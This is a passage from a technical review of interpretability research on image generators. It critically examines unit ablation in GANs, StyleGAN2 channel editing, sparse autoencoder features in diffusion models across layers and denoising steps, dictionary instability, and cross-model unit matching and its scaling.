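Some units are associated with visible faults instead of objects. Bau and colleagues took a sample of 1,000 pictures and looked at the ten that most strongly activated each of the 512 units in layer 4. They picked out 20 units whose pictures had obvious distortions. The whole process took about ten minutes. They then ablated all 20 units.

They measured the result with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). For real pictures (r) and generated ones (g), it compares the mean μ of the classifier's features and their covariance Σ, which records how they vary together:

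$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower value means that the two sets are more alike, and identical statistics would give 0.

| Pictures | FID | Share of judgements preferring the changed picture |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.16 | – |
| 20 artifact units ablated | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units ablated | 43.17 | 49.9% |

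The control shows that switching off 20 random units does not improve the pictures. The human judgements also matter, because FID could fall due to changes that people don't notice.

However, the FID improvement was measured only on bad pictures, 10,000 generated images that strongly activated the artifact units. So 43.16 is not the generator's ordinary FID, and the gain on a typical picture is probably smaller. Bau and colleagues also write that the repaired network beats state-of-the-art GANs, but these figures can't support that claim because published FID scores for other generators normally come from ordinary samples.

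They also tried to find the artifact units automatically. For each unit, they took the 10,000 pictures that activated it most from a pool of 200,000 and computed their FID against real photographs. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, 10 were among the 20 they had picked by hand, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Ablating the 20 automatically chosen units also improved the pictures. The other 10 units are not necessarily errors, but FID can be misleading for a single unit. A unit that draws an uncommon object may score badly because all its pictures contain that object, even if they look realistic.

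### Single channels in StyleGAN2

Later editing work often changed units by degrees instead of forcing them on or off. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, studied StyleGAN2, a successor to StyleGAN. Each channel in StyleGAN2 has one adjustable number, called a style parameter, that controls how strongly the channel's map varies. Changing this number affects the channel across the whole picture, so the user doesn't choose a position. The visible change can still be local if the channel matters only in one area, such as the hair.

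To find such channels, Wu and colleagues computed how much each part of the picture would change if they altered a style parameter slightly. They kept the most affected cells, as many as the concept's region contained, and scored the overlap:

$$\mathrm{OC}_{u,c} = \frac{\left|(G_u > t_{u,c}) \cap M_c\right|}{|M_c|^{2}}.$$

Here $G_u$ is the map of changes on a 32×32 grid, $t_{u,c}$ is the threshold, and $M_c$ is the region of concept c. The square in the denominator favours small regions, so a perfect match scores 0.1 for a region of 10 cells but 0.01 for one of 100. A channel counted as locally active if the same region scored highest in most of 1,000 pictures and no other region scored highest more than half as often.

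| Training photographs | Channels tested | Locally active | Most common regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FFHQ) | 6,048 | 1,871 (30.9%) | Clothes, hair |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 (15.3%) | Windows, wheels |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 (7.8%) | Bed |

Most of these channels are in the middle layers, as are most object labels in the Progressive GAN. Unlike an IoU label, the score measures influence on the picture, so a channel with no effect on later layers can't score high. However, it covers only small changes, and it shows where a channel changes the picture but not how. The three percentages are hard to compare because face photographs in FFHQ are aligned, which may make it easier for one region to score highest repeatedly, and because Wu and colleagues used a different segmentation model for faces.

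Many of the channels Wu and colleagues examined made specific changes. Four channels for the ear region separately controlled whether the ear was visible, what shape it was and whether it had an earring. They judged that between four and ten of the ten most localised channels for each region of the face had a meaningful effect.

They then searched for channels that control a particular attribute, such as grey hair. In example pictures with the attribute, they measured how far each channel's style parameter deviated from its usual value. They scored each channel by its average deviation divided by the spread of that deviation across the examples, so channels that deviated consistently scored highly. They did this for 26 attributes with 1,000 examples each, then checked the top 30 channels for each attribute by hand. They found at least one controlling channel for 16 attributes, and for 14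 of these the top-ranked channel worked. They found no single channel that cleanly controlled any of the other ten, which included "young" and "chubby", presumably because each involves several visible changes at once.

A good edit changes the intended attribute and little else. Wu and colleagues proposed attribute dependency to measure this. They change the target attribute's classifier score by a fixed amount and measure how much the scores for other attributes change, relative to their normal variation. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, their single-channel edits had smaller side effects than two earlier methods, GANSpace and InterFaceGAN, which change many channels together. This test is narrow because it covers only three attributes, which are among those best suited to single-channel edits.

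To edit a real photograph, the user must first find style parameters that reproduce it. Wu and colleagues found that optimising these parameters directly gave the closest copies but unnatural edits, while optimising w, the vector from which StyleGAN2 calculates them, gave more natural edits but poorer copies. They compromised by training a network to estimate the style parameters and then refining its estimate for only 50 steps. Fitting the photograph too closely seems to push the parameters into combinations that the generator never uses for its own pictures, where a channel may no longer have its usual effect.

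### Removing text units from a classifier

Free-text descriptions can also guide edits, although the best-known test used a classifier. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on ten kinds of object. Half of the training pictures had the object's name written in the top-left corner, so the network could learn to read the name instead of recognising the object. On test pictures with random names, most of them wrong, accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on pictures without misleading text.

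MILAN described 1,024 units, and 300 of the descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter". Hernandez and colleagues ranked these 300 units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on ordinary validation pictures, then deleted them starting with the least important. Deleting 13 units raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 percentage points, a little under half of the gap. Applying the same ranking to all units, whatever their descriptions, gained less than 1 point, so most of the benefit came from the descriptions.

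The gain of 4.9 points is slightly optimistic because Hernandez and colleagues used misleading pictures to decide when to stop deleting, and someone repairing a network in practice might not have such pictures. Without them, the gain was 3.1 points.

They also used descriptions to predict which units matter in a ResNet18 trained on the full ImageNet collection. Removing units whose descriptions contained many adjectives or prepositions hurt accuracy more than removing random units. Removing units whose descriptions combined very different things, such as dog faces and cupcakes, hurt it less.

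### Whether the best match is the best place to edit

A successful edit shows that the chosen units can change the picture, but not that the generator represents the concept there or that editing elsewhere would work less well. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) cite the 2020 experiments by Bau and colleagues among many studies that edit a model at one location to support the claim that it represents something there. They tested the assumption behind this practice on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model.

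First, they located 652 facts by causal tracing. For a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", they added noise to the subject so that the model no longer completed the sentence with "Seattle". They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. A large recovery means those layers carry the fact. Next, they changed the weights of single layers to make the model give a false answer instead, and compared the success of each edit with the recovery at that layer.

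Tracing results and editing success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. Edits also worked well at many layers where tracing had not located the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that a strong change in one layer can override information that builds up across other layers.

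*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) took this further with attention heads, which are small components of a transformer layer. It searched for the most effective edit at each of 24 randomly chosen heads in a language model. At five of these heads, the best edit changed how truthful the model was as effectively as the best edits elsewhere, although truthfulness was hard to read from the activations of any of the five.

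Image generators show a similar gap between finding and editing. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) applied causal tracing to Stable Diffusion. Knowledge of styles and objects was spread across the denoising network but concentrated in one layer of the text encoder, which converts the prompt into numbers. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) gave a few neighbouring layers of the denoising network a prompt without the artist's name, while the other layers received the full prompt. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing the prompt for two layers was enough to remove an artist's style. The two results are compatible because causal tracing measures where restoring information helps, while the second method measures where withholding it has an effect.

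An edit may fail even when it targets layers that control the output. In most of the models they tested, Basu and colleagues could remove styles by rewriting the weights of the controlling layers they had found. They also found such layers in a model called DeepFloyd, although which layers they were varied with the prompt. The same kind of rewriting did not work there. They attribute this to DeepFloyd's text encoder, which spreads information about the subject over more words than their edit takes into account.

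They also ranked 1,280 individual neurons in the controlling layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 by how differently each responded to prompts with and without an artist's name, then switched off the top 30, 50 or 100. Switching off more neurons removed more of the style but also made the pictures worse, probably because the neurons carry other information too. Researchers who steer diffusion models with learned features face the same trade-off between a strong edit and unwanted changes.

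The language-model results weaken some of the unit-editing evidence more than the rest. Hase and colleagues optimised their changes to produce a chosen output, and an optimised change can succeed in many parts of a model. Setting units to zero leaves much less room for this, and random units gave no benefit in the artifact experiment. The optimised sets for trees and windows fall in between, because the search chooses the units but not their values. A useful control would be to draw 100 units at random, excluding those with tree labels, and run the same search for the best 20 among them. If that set removed nearly as many trees, the labels would identify one convenient place to intervene among several.

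## Comparing layers and denoising steps in diffusion models

A diffusion model runs the same network at every denoising step, so each unit produces a new activation map each time. The bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.4, where its grid is coarsest, has 1,280 channels with 8×8 maps, so generating one picture in 50 steps produces 64,000 maps. Anyone comparing units therefore has to specify the step as well as the layer.

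### One unit at many steps

In a diffusion model, a unit's IoU with a concept compares the unit's mask at one denoising step with the concept's mask in the finished image. That image does not exist yet at the first step, so a low IoU with "sofa" there can mean either that the unit responds to something else or that the sofa's position is not yet determined. The same unit could also match different concepts at different steps, such as sofas at step 25 and woven fabric at step 50.

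A unit's role can change between denoising steps because the network also receives the current step number. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers feed this number into each residual block of the usual network, so the same weights can have different effects at early and late steps.

Text enters the network through cross-attention. At each grid position, the network compares its activations with a vector for each word of the prompt and mixes in information from the words that match best. A unit may therefore be active because the prompt mentions a sofa, even if no sofa appears in the picture, so the choice of prompts for the probe images affects the labels.

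Many diffusion models also run the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty text, and exaggerate the difference between the two noise estimates:

$$\tilde{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon_{\text{empty}} + w\,(\varepsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \varepsilon_{\text{empty}}).$$

Suppose an intervention shifts either estimate by δ. If researchers apply it in both runs, the shift cancels inside the brackets and the result moves by only δ. With a typical w of 7.5, applying it only in the prompt run moves the result by 7.5δ, while adding it in the prompt run and subtracting it in the empty run moves the result by (2w − 1)δ, or 14δ. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) saw this pattern in *One-Step is Enough* when they added a "tiger texture" to SDXL images. The texture was invisible when they added it in both runs, even at double strength, and worked best when they added it in one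 run and subtracted it in the other.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The tiger texture was a learned feature rather than a unit. Most work on diffusion models labels learned features because a layer may store more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over several units, which is called superposition. This requires directions that barely interfere with each other, and a large layer has many. Surkov and colleagues cite a mathematical result that a space of d dimensions has at least exp(dε²/8) directions of length 1 whose pairwise dot products are all at most ε. For 1,280 dimensions and ε = 0.3, that is about 1.8 million directions.

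A sparse autoencoder looks for these directions. It takes the activations at one grid position as a vector x of d numbers and works as follows:

1. The encoder turns x into a score for each of n features, where n is usually several times d.
2. The k highest scores remain, and all others become zero.
3. The decoder adds up the directions of the remaining features, each multiplied by its score.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder so that this sum comes closer to x.

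In symbols,

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b))\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b,$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2, \qquad e = x - \hat{x}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one learned feature, and together the columns form the dictionary. The second term of the loss trains "dead" features, which have stopped activating, to reconstruct the error $e$ left by the active features; $\hat{e}$ is their reconstruction of it. Some autoencoders replace step 2 with a penalty on the sum of the scores, which also pushes most scores to zero.

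Suppose a layer has two units and represents three concepts, with the directions sofa (1, 0), lamp (0, 1) and rug (0.6, 0.8). The activations at one position are (3, 4). Labeling each unit separately suggests a sofa and a lamp. An encoder that uses the same three directions computes scores of 3, 4 and 5. If it keeps only the highest score (k = 1), the rug remains, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) reproduces (3, 4) exactly. The sofa and lamp together would also reproduce the activations, but they need two features instead of one. Both units are polysemantic, since the first responds to sofas and rugs and the second to lamps and rugs.

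A learned feature has an activation map, just as a unit does, because the encoder runs at every grid position. Unlike units, which are fixed parts of the generator, features come from a second training run, and their number is chosen by researchers. To switch a feature on, researchers add its direction to all the layer's activations.

The reconstruction also leaves much out. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained dictionaries of 5,120 features on three blocks (groups of neighbouring layers) of Stable Diffusion 1.4. With 20 features active at each position, the dictionaries for runs with a prompt explained between 45% and 65% of the variance in the activations, so labels on these features cannot describe the remaining variance.

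### From learned features to labels

The labelling methods for units also work for learned features. Tinaz and colleagues generated pictures from 40,000 prompts, used existing models to name and outline the objects, and labelled each feature with every object whose mask overlapped the feature's activation map with an IoU above 0.5. This cutoff is ten times the one used for GANs in 2018, but they appear to apply it to individual pictures, where a high IoU is easier to reach than in a score pooled across pictures. They avoided language models because these can report objects that aren't in the pictures and can process only a few dozen pictures per feature.

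Surkov and colleagues used GPT-4o to label features. For each feature, they gave it pictures without the feature, pictures with rising activation and the five with the highest activation, and it wrote a phrase of at most 15 words, such as "Yarn and Knitting Textiles". To check each phrase, they generated pictures from the 100 prompts whose wording most resembled it. The feature was active somewhere in 60% of these pictures, compared with 6% for random prompts. The labels are therefore informative, but either they are often too broad or slightly wrong, or the generator did not always draw what the prompt described. GPT-4o's phrases were satisfactory for only one of the four blocks studied, a block whose features have large visible effects.

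In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) start from the concept instead. They train an autoencoder on the bottleneck, then train a linear map from its features to a change in the activations that produces a given edit, such as making a face smile. They treat the features with the largest weights in this map as the features for "smiling". They score an edit by dividing the change in the target attribute by the average change in other attributes. For smiling, their method scored 4.47, compared with 3.36 for the best of five other editing methods. For big noses, youth and beards, its lead was at most 0.13, while the spread around its scores was between 0.6 and 1.1.

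This makes the label consistent with the edit by design, but the search will select features for any concept, however poorly the features match it. The edit also uses new directions trained to produce the smile instead of the features' own decoder directions, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the selected features represented smiling beforehand.

The main studies also differ in how they treat denoising steps. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) train a single dictionary on sequences of steps.

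| Study | Generator | Location | Features | Active at a position | Steps used for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surkov and colleagues | SDXL Turbo | 4 of 11 cross-attention blocks | 5,120 per block | 10 to 160 | One-step generation |
| Shabalin and colleagues | FLUX.1 Schnell | Layer 18 | 64,000 | 64 | One-step generation |
| Tinaz and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 3 blocks | 5,120 per dictionary | 10 or 20 | First, middle and last, each with its own dictionary |
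| He and colleagues | Models of faces, churches and animals | Bottleneck | More than the layer's channels | Limited by a penalty | 50 from the noisier half |
| Yeung and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Bottleneck | 3,840 | 50 on average, over the whole sequence | 6 of 50, together |

Learned features usually fit a single description better than units do. Surkov and colleagues used CLIP to measure how similar the pictures that activate the same feature or unit are to each other. In the four blocks, features scored 0.70 to 0.76 and units scored 0.65 to 0.67. For comparison, random pictures scored 0.57 and pictures from the same prompt scored 0.89.

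### What the blocks contribute

Stable Diffusion and SDXL use a U-Net. Its first half, the encoder, shrinks the grid, and its second half, the decoder, enlarges it. SDXL Turbo also uses a U-Net but can generate an image in one step. Surkov and colleagues switched off, one at a time, the blocks that process its text prompt and kept the four that mattered most. They then strengthened or weakened single features and measured how much the pixels changed, on a scale up to 765.

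| Block | Apparent role | Change where the feature is active | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 (encoder) | Composition | 148.2 | 116.0 |
| mid.0 (bottleneck) | Unclear | 69.2 | 32.2 |
| up.0.0 (decoder) | Local details | 105.3 | 38.4 |
| up.0.1 (decoder) | Colour, texture and style | 125.0 | 26.8 |

The figures are for the strongest weakening. The original caption gives the two columns in the opposite order, but the accompanying text supports the order used here. Features in down.2.1 change the whole picture, so their activation maps are a poor guide to where an edit will show. Features in the two decoder blocks mostly change the areas where they are active.

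In a second experiment, Surkov and colleagues moved features between pictures. They generated pairs of pictures from the same noise, using prompts that differed in one respect, such as a bunny and a pig. They ranked features by how much more active they were on the pig than on the bunny, then added the top ones while the model generated the bunny. Most of the features selected for changes of colour, material, background or style came from up.0.1, and most of those for changes to objects, content or pose came from up.0.0. Features moved the picture towards the new prompt with less unwanted change than units did, for every type of edit except deleting an object.

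The ranking rarely selected features from down.2.1, although these had strong effects when the researchers edited by hand. This is probably because both pictures in a pair start from the same noise and have nearly the same prompt, so they already share a composition, which leaves little for a composition block to change.

Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, reports an experiment that compares layers without labels or a dictionary. It generates two pictures in parallel and, at every denoising step, replaces one layer's representation in the first run with the representation from the second. Repeating this for each layer shows what each one transfers. In almost all the diffusion models, some layers transferred the picture's structure, others its content, and others its colours and surface details.

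In most models, the content layers came before the surface layers, but in Stable Diffusion 1.4 they came after. The most important layers were late in the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, in the bottleneck and early decoder in SDXL, and entirely in the decoder in Kandinsky. Schaerf also found the division between content and surface layers in transformers such as FLUX, which have no encoder and decoder halves. Comparing the middle layers of two diffusion models is therefore fair only if a test like this has first established what those layers do.

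Schaerf concludes that diffusion models divide among their layers the information that a GAN holds in one latent code, the vector that determines the whole picture. No single layer of the diffusion models determined the whole picture, but this difference from GANs follows partly from the architecture. In a Progressive GAN, everything passes through every layer, so replacing all of one layer's activations with those from a second picture would always produce the second picture. A U-Net has skip connections that carry the first picture's information around the replaced layer. Yang and colleagues found that GAN layers also specialise, with separate layers for layout, objects and colour in StyleGAN.

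The two experiments seem to conflict on how important SDXL's bottleneck is. It was important when Schaerf swapped it, but editing mid.0 had little effect in Surkov and colleagues' experiment. The experiments used different versions of the model and different interventions. The bottleneck's activations include what earlier blocks such as down.2.1 added, and a swap may replace all of that, whereas Surkov and colleagues changed only what mid.0 adds.

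An edit's effect also depends on the rest of the picture. In FLUX, Shabalin and colleagues found that a feature for anime style worked with the prompt "A cartoon" but not with "A person". Similarly, door units in a GAN had no effect in the sky. A feature that appears inactive in one test may therefore work with a different prompt.

### What the steps contribute

To find out when the layout forms, Tinaz and colleagues tried to predict the finished picture's layout from features at a single step. For each grid position, they looked up the objects associated with its most active features, then marked the positions that best matched a word from the prompt. At the first step, before the network's output showed anything recognisable, the masks predicted from the bottleneck's features had an IoU of about 0.26 with the objects in the final picture. By the middle step, accuracy had nearly levelled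 off.

An IoU of 0.26 is hard to interpret on its own, because marking the whole picture would give the same score for an object that covers 26% of it. Their interventions are better evidence. For ten objects, they switched features on in one quarter of the picture, suppressed them elsewhere, and checked whether the object appeared in that quarter. They also added features for "cartoon", "sea and sand" and "painting" everywhere, and counted this as a success if CLIP rated the picture closer to the concept after the edit.

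| Stage | Strength of the layout edit | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edits that succeeded | Average gain in CLIP similarity | Change to the picture (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4,000 | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 400 | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 1,000 | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Chance is 25% for the quarters. LPIPS measures how much the style edit visibly changes the picture, with 0 meaning no difference. Early style edits rearranged the scene without giving it the style, middle ones changed the style and kept the layout, and late ones altered only small textures. The success rates alone would be misleading, because any increase counts as a success and a random change might succeed half the time.

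The layout comparison is flawed because the early edits were ten times as strong as the middle ones. Tinaz and colleagues needed the stronger early edits because skip connections and the run with the empty text bypass the edit. Part of the drop from 80% to 35% could therefore come from the middle edits being weaker. However, they saw middle-stage edits distort images without changing the layout, which suggests that stronger edits would mostly have damaged the images.

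Labels also became more specific over the denoising steps. At the middle step, features for "church" covered the whole building, while at the last step they left out the doors and windows, probably because more specific features covered those parts instead. The object names attached to each feature also became more alike. Their average similarity to the feature's mean rose from 0.588 at the first step to 0.664 at the last.

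Because each step has its own dictionary, feature 1722 at one step is unrelated to feature 1722 at another. Tinaz and colleagues matched features across steps by the similarity of their labels, a method that misses any feature that keeps its role but gets a different label.

Surkov and colleagues avoided the matching problem by using one dictionary throughout. They trained it on SDXL Turbo's one-step pictures, and it still reconstructed activations well over four steps and over 20 steps of the original SDXL. The pattern of active features was also very similar from one step to the next. But similarity between neighbouring steps doesn't show that a label from the first step still applies at the last, because small changes can add up. If neighbouring steps had a similarity of 0.95, each step would turn the pattern by about 18 degrees, and five turns in the same direction would leave no overlap.

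Much of that similarity may be content that the network carries forward. Yeung and colleagues recorded the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six steps, each ten apart, and could predict 67% of the variance at the later ones from the step before with a linear formula. They subtracted this prediction,

$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the normalised activation at the i-th recorded step, and trained one dictionary on the first activation together with the five remainders. Each learned feature then has a direction for every recorded step, and its strength over time shows when it adds something new. With this method, 64% of features had at least three fifths of their effect in one interval between recorded steps, compared with 4% when the dictionary learned from the raw activations.

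To test the timing, researchers switched the prompt partway through denoising, for instance from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known steps. The five features that changed most identified the step of the switch in 60% of 1,160 cases, compared with 25% by chance. The dictionary for raw activations did no better than chance, because most of its features start at the beginning. Separate dictionaries for each step can also locate a switch, but they cannot follow a feature from one step to the next.

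However, the method explains less of the variance in the activations, 47% instead of 58%. It also shows when a feature acts but not what it means. Yeung and colleagues leave the features' causal role open, and the five features could not identify the kind of edit. Identifying the concept would still require labels like those of Tinaz and colleagues.

### When a second dictionary gives different features

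A generator's units stay the same each time researchers study it, but the features learned from it may change. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on language models, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features one to one to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same match in the encoder and the decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

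In the small model Pythia 160M, 42% of about 32,000 features were shared, compared with 30% of 131,000 in Llama 3 8B. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of one dictionary's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had descriptions that predicted their activity well, so they were not all noise. A single dictionary therefore misses meaningful features that another would contain.

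The features an autoencoder learns also depend on the size of its dictionary. Larger dictionaries overlapped less between seeds, and a general feature in a small dictionary may split into several specific ones in a larger one. Paulo and Belrose also cite work by Leask and colleagues in which a second autoencoder broke single features into more specific ones, so the original features were not basic building blocks. The number of features labelled "church" therefore depends on the size of the dictionary as well as on the generator. For layer 18 of FLUX.1 Schnell, Surkov and colleagues trained 12,288 features and Shabalin and colleagues 64,000, so their counts of features with a given label are not directly comparable.

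The percentages come from language models and may differ for image generators. Most of the diffusion dictionaries are much smaller, which should make them more stable. But all the diffusion dictionaries except the one in CASL keep only a set number of the highest scores, either exactly or on average, and Paulo and Belrose found this design less stable than one with a penalty on the scores.

This instability especially affects comparisons between steps. When Tinaz and colleagues train one dictionary for the first step and another for the last, some of the difference between the two could arise even if the generator's representations had not changed. A useful control would be to train two dictionaries on the same step with different seeds, and to count a difference between steps only where it exceeds the difference between those two. Using the same seed for every dictionary can make representations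 look more alike than they are. Paulo and Belrose suspect that one study found matching features in neighbouring layers of a language model partly because every dictionary had the same starting weights.

Some remedies are simple. Longer training increased the overlap, and researchers can train several dictionaries and keep the features that recur, although this discards some meaningful ones. Paulo and Belrose describe another approach, which trains two autoencoders together and forces their features to match. Fel, Lubana and colleagues proposed a more stable kind of dictionary for large vision models in *Archetypal SAE* (2025), cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). Shabalin and colleagues also tried building the dictionary from actual activations instead of random starting weights. This removes one source of chance, but they did not test whether the dictionary stays the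 same when the training pictures change.

Agreement between dictionaries would still not prove that a feature corresponds to one concept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, training to reconstruct the activations cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. If every lamp in the probe images is lit, dictionaries trained from different seeds may all learn one feature for the lamp and its glow. Prompts for unlit lamps would help separate the two.

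## Matching units between models without labels

Comparing two units by their labels is indirect, because it relies on a list of concepts or a model that writes descriptions. Researchers can instead run two models on the same images, look for units that are active in the same parts of those images, and name them afterwards or not at all. Li and colleagues paired the units of classifiers this way in 2015. An ordinary GAN takes no images as input, so the method in *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) feeds the images the GAN generates to the other model.

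### From activation maps to shared units

The other model has to be a recognition network, meaning one that takes a picture as input, such as a classifier. The procedure has six steps:

1. Generate pictures from random inputs and record the activation map of every unit in the GAN.
2. Run the same pictures through the recognition network and record its maps too.
3. For each pair of units, enlarge the smaller map to the size of the larger one.
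4. Compute how strongly the two units correlate over all positions in all pictures.
5. Keep the pair only if each unit is among the other's five best matches.
6. Match the GAN with itself in the same way, and group units that match each other into one concept.

The measure in step 4 is the Pearson correlation. If the two units have the values $a_{i,x}$ and $b_{i,x}$ at position x of picture i, with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, it is

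$$\rho = \frac{\sum_{i,x}(a_{i,x}-\bar a)(b_{i,x}-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,x}(a_{i,x}-\bar a)^2\;\sum_{i,x}(b_{i,x}-\bar b)^2}}.$$

Suppose one unit has the values 0, 0, 2 and 4 at four positions and the other has 1, 1, 2 and 3. Each value of the second unit is half the corresponding value of the first, plus one, so the correlation is 1. Correlation is therefore unaffected by differences in scale between networks, and unlike IoU, it doesn't require choosing an activation threshold.

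Step 5 removes one-sided matches. A recognition unit that is active on the whole foreground may be the best match for dozens of specialised GAN units, but only five of them can be among its own best matches. However, the rule sets no minimum correlation, so a weakly correlated pair can pass if neither unit has a better match.

The 2023 experiments covered three GANs (BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL) and five recognition networks, which had learned from class labels, captions or images alone. Each run used 1,600 generated pictures and typically produced about 50 concepts. When a run included several recognition networks, a GAN unit counted only if it had a match in every one.

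For pictures of tench, a kind of fish, some of the shared units corresponded to the fish and others to a person's head, hand and shirt. Others followed contours, shading and skin tone. The segmentation model in *GAN Dissection* has no class for contours or shading, so it could not have labelled the units that followed them.

People still have to work out what a shared unit responds to, and its activation maps can be misleading. One unit was active on red hats. To find out whether it responded to the hat or the colour, the researchers started from several random GAN inputs and searched for ones that reproduced the unit's map. The resulting pictures had the colour red in common.

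Matched units also helped to reproduce real photographs with StyleGAN-XL. The usual approach searches for an input whose picture resembles the photograph. The researchers added a second goal of activating the GAN's shared units in the same places as their partners in the recognition networks. Across 5,000 photographs, this raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel agreement, from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels. With photographs of dogs and a GAN trained on cats, using only the second goal produced cats in the dogs' poses. The matches therefore carry useful information about layout, although a comparison with randomly paired units would show how much of the gain depends on the pairing.

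Some matches are spurious. In one picture of a dog with its mouth closed, a StyleGAN-XL unit and its matched unit in a recognition network were both active where the tongue would normally be. Both units apparently responded to what usually surrounds a tongue, so agreement between two networks doesn't rule out a shared error.

### More shared units, but a smaller share

The method failed on diffusion models in 2023. The researchers suspected that the noisy picture entering each denoising step determines the result more than any single unit does. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) used diffusion transformers that generate a picture in one step, so each unit has one map per picture. The researchers matched units in these generators with units in three families of recognition networks on 50,000 generated pictures, using models of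 up to about 5 billion parameters. They also matched language models of up to about 30 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of text. This time a pair counted only if each unit was the other's best match.

In both domains, the number of shared units R grew as a power of the number of units N,

$$R = c\,N^{\alpha},$$

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, a network with ten times as many units has $10^{0.6}$, or about four, times as many shared ones. Their share of the network falls to 40% of its former value. If 4,000 of 40,000 units were shared (10%), about 16,000 of 400,000 would be (4%).

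| Exponent α | Shared units after tenfold growth | Share compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 32% |
| 0.6 | 4.0 times as many | 40% |
| 0.7 | 5.0 times as many | 50% |

The curves fit the data closely, with an R² of about 0.99, but each has only three to six points. The longer vision curves also combine different generators, with Pixel Mean Flow for the three smaller sizes, then Sana and FLUX.2, so part of their trend could come from differences between these generators. The language results are stronger because one curve follows six sizes of the Pythia family, all trained on the same text.

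A larger network offers more candidates for a match, so the number of matches might rise by chance. Dravid and colleagues tested this by matching untrained networks with random weights. They found few pairs and no steady increase with size. In a second control, they shuffled the positions of one trained network's activations, which kept each unit's values but broke their connection to the input. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained. When they accepted more than just the best match for each unit, they found more pairs, but the exponent stayed in a narrow range below 1.

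Counts for the recognition network DINOv3 did not rise steadily with model size, although those for its predecessor, DINOv2, did. Dravid and colleagues suspect that DINOv3's training changes how its units are organised, because it pushes the intermediate layers to keep statistics from earlier in training.

### Competition for clean units

Dravid and colleagues attribute the shrinking share to competition for units. In their theory, a network stores more concepts than it has units, and some concepts reduce its errors more than others. The concept with rank r has importance $w_r \propto r^{-\beta}$, with β greater than 1, so importance falls quickly with rank.

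The isolation $s_r$ of concept r is the variance in a unit's activity due to r divided by the variance due to everything else, measured in the unit where this ratio is highest. If two networks each have a unit with isolation $s_r$ for the same concept, and the rest of the two units' activity is unrelated, the units correlate at $s_r/(1 + s_r)$. This correlation is 0.5 for an isolation of 1 and 0.9 for an isolation of 9. Units that isolate a concept well therefore match across networks, while units that mix concepts are hard to match because each network mixes them differently.

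The theory assumes that a network has a limited budget of isolation, proportional to its size, and spends it as usefully as possible:

$$\max_{s_r \ge 0}\;\sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N.$$

Because of the logarithm, making a badly mixed concept cleaner is worth more than purifying one that is already clean. At the best allocation, a little extra isolation has the same value for every concept that receives any, so $w_r/(1+s_r)$ is constant among them. This gives

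$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad\text{for } r < r_0,$$

and zero isolation for all concepts beyond rank $r_0$. Putting this back into the budget shows that $r_0$ grows roughly as $N^{1/\beta}$. The number of concepts isolated well enough to match grows at the same rate.

With β = 2 and κ = 1, the cutoff is exactly $r_0 = 1 + \sqrt{N}$ if we treat the ranking as continuous. A network of 10,000 units isolates about 100 concepts to some degree, and one of a million units isolates about 1,000. The isolation of the tenth most important concept rises from about 100 in the smaller network to about 10,000 in the larger one. The theory thus predicts that larger networks have more shared units and that these units are cleaner.

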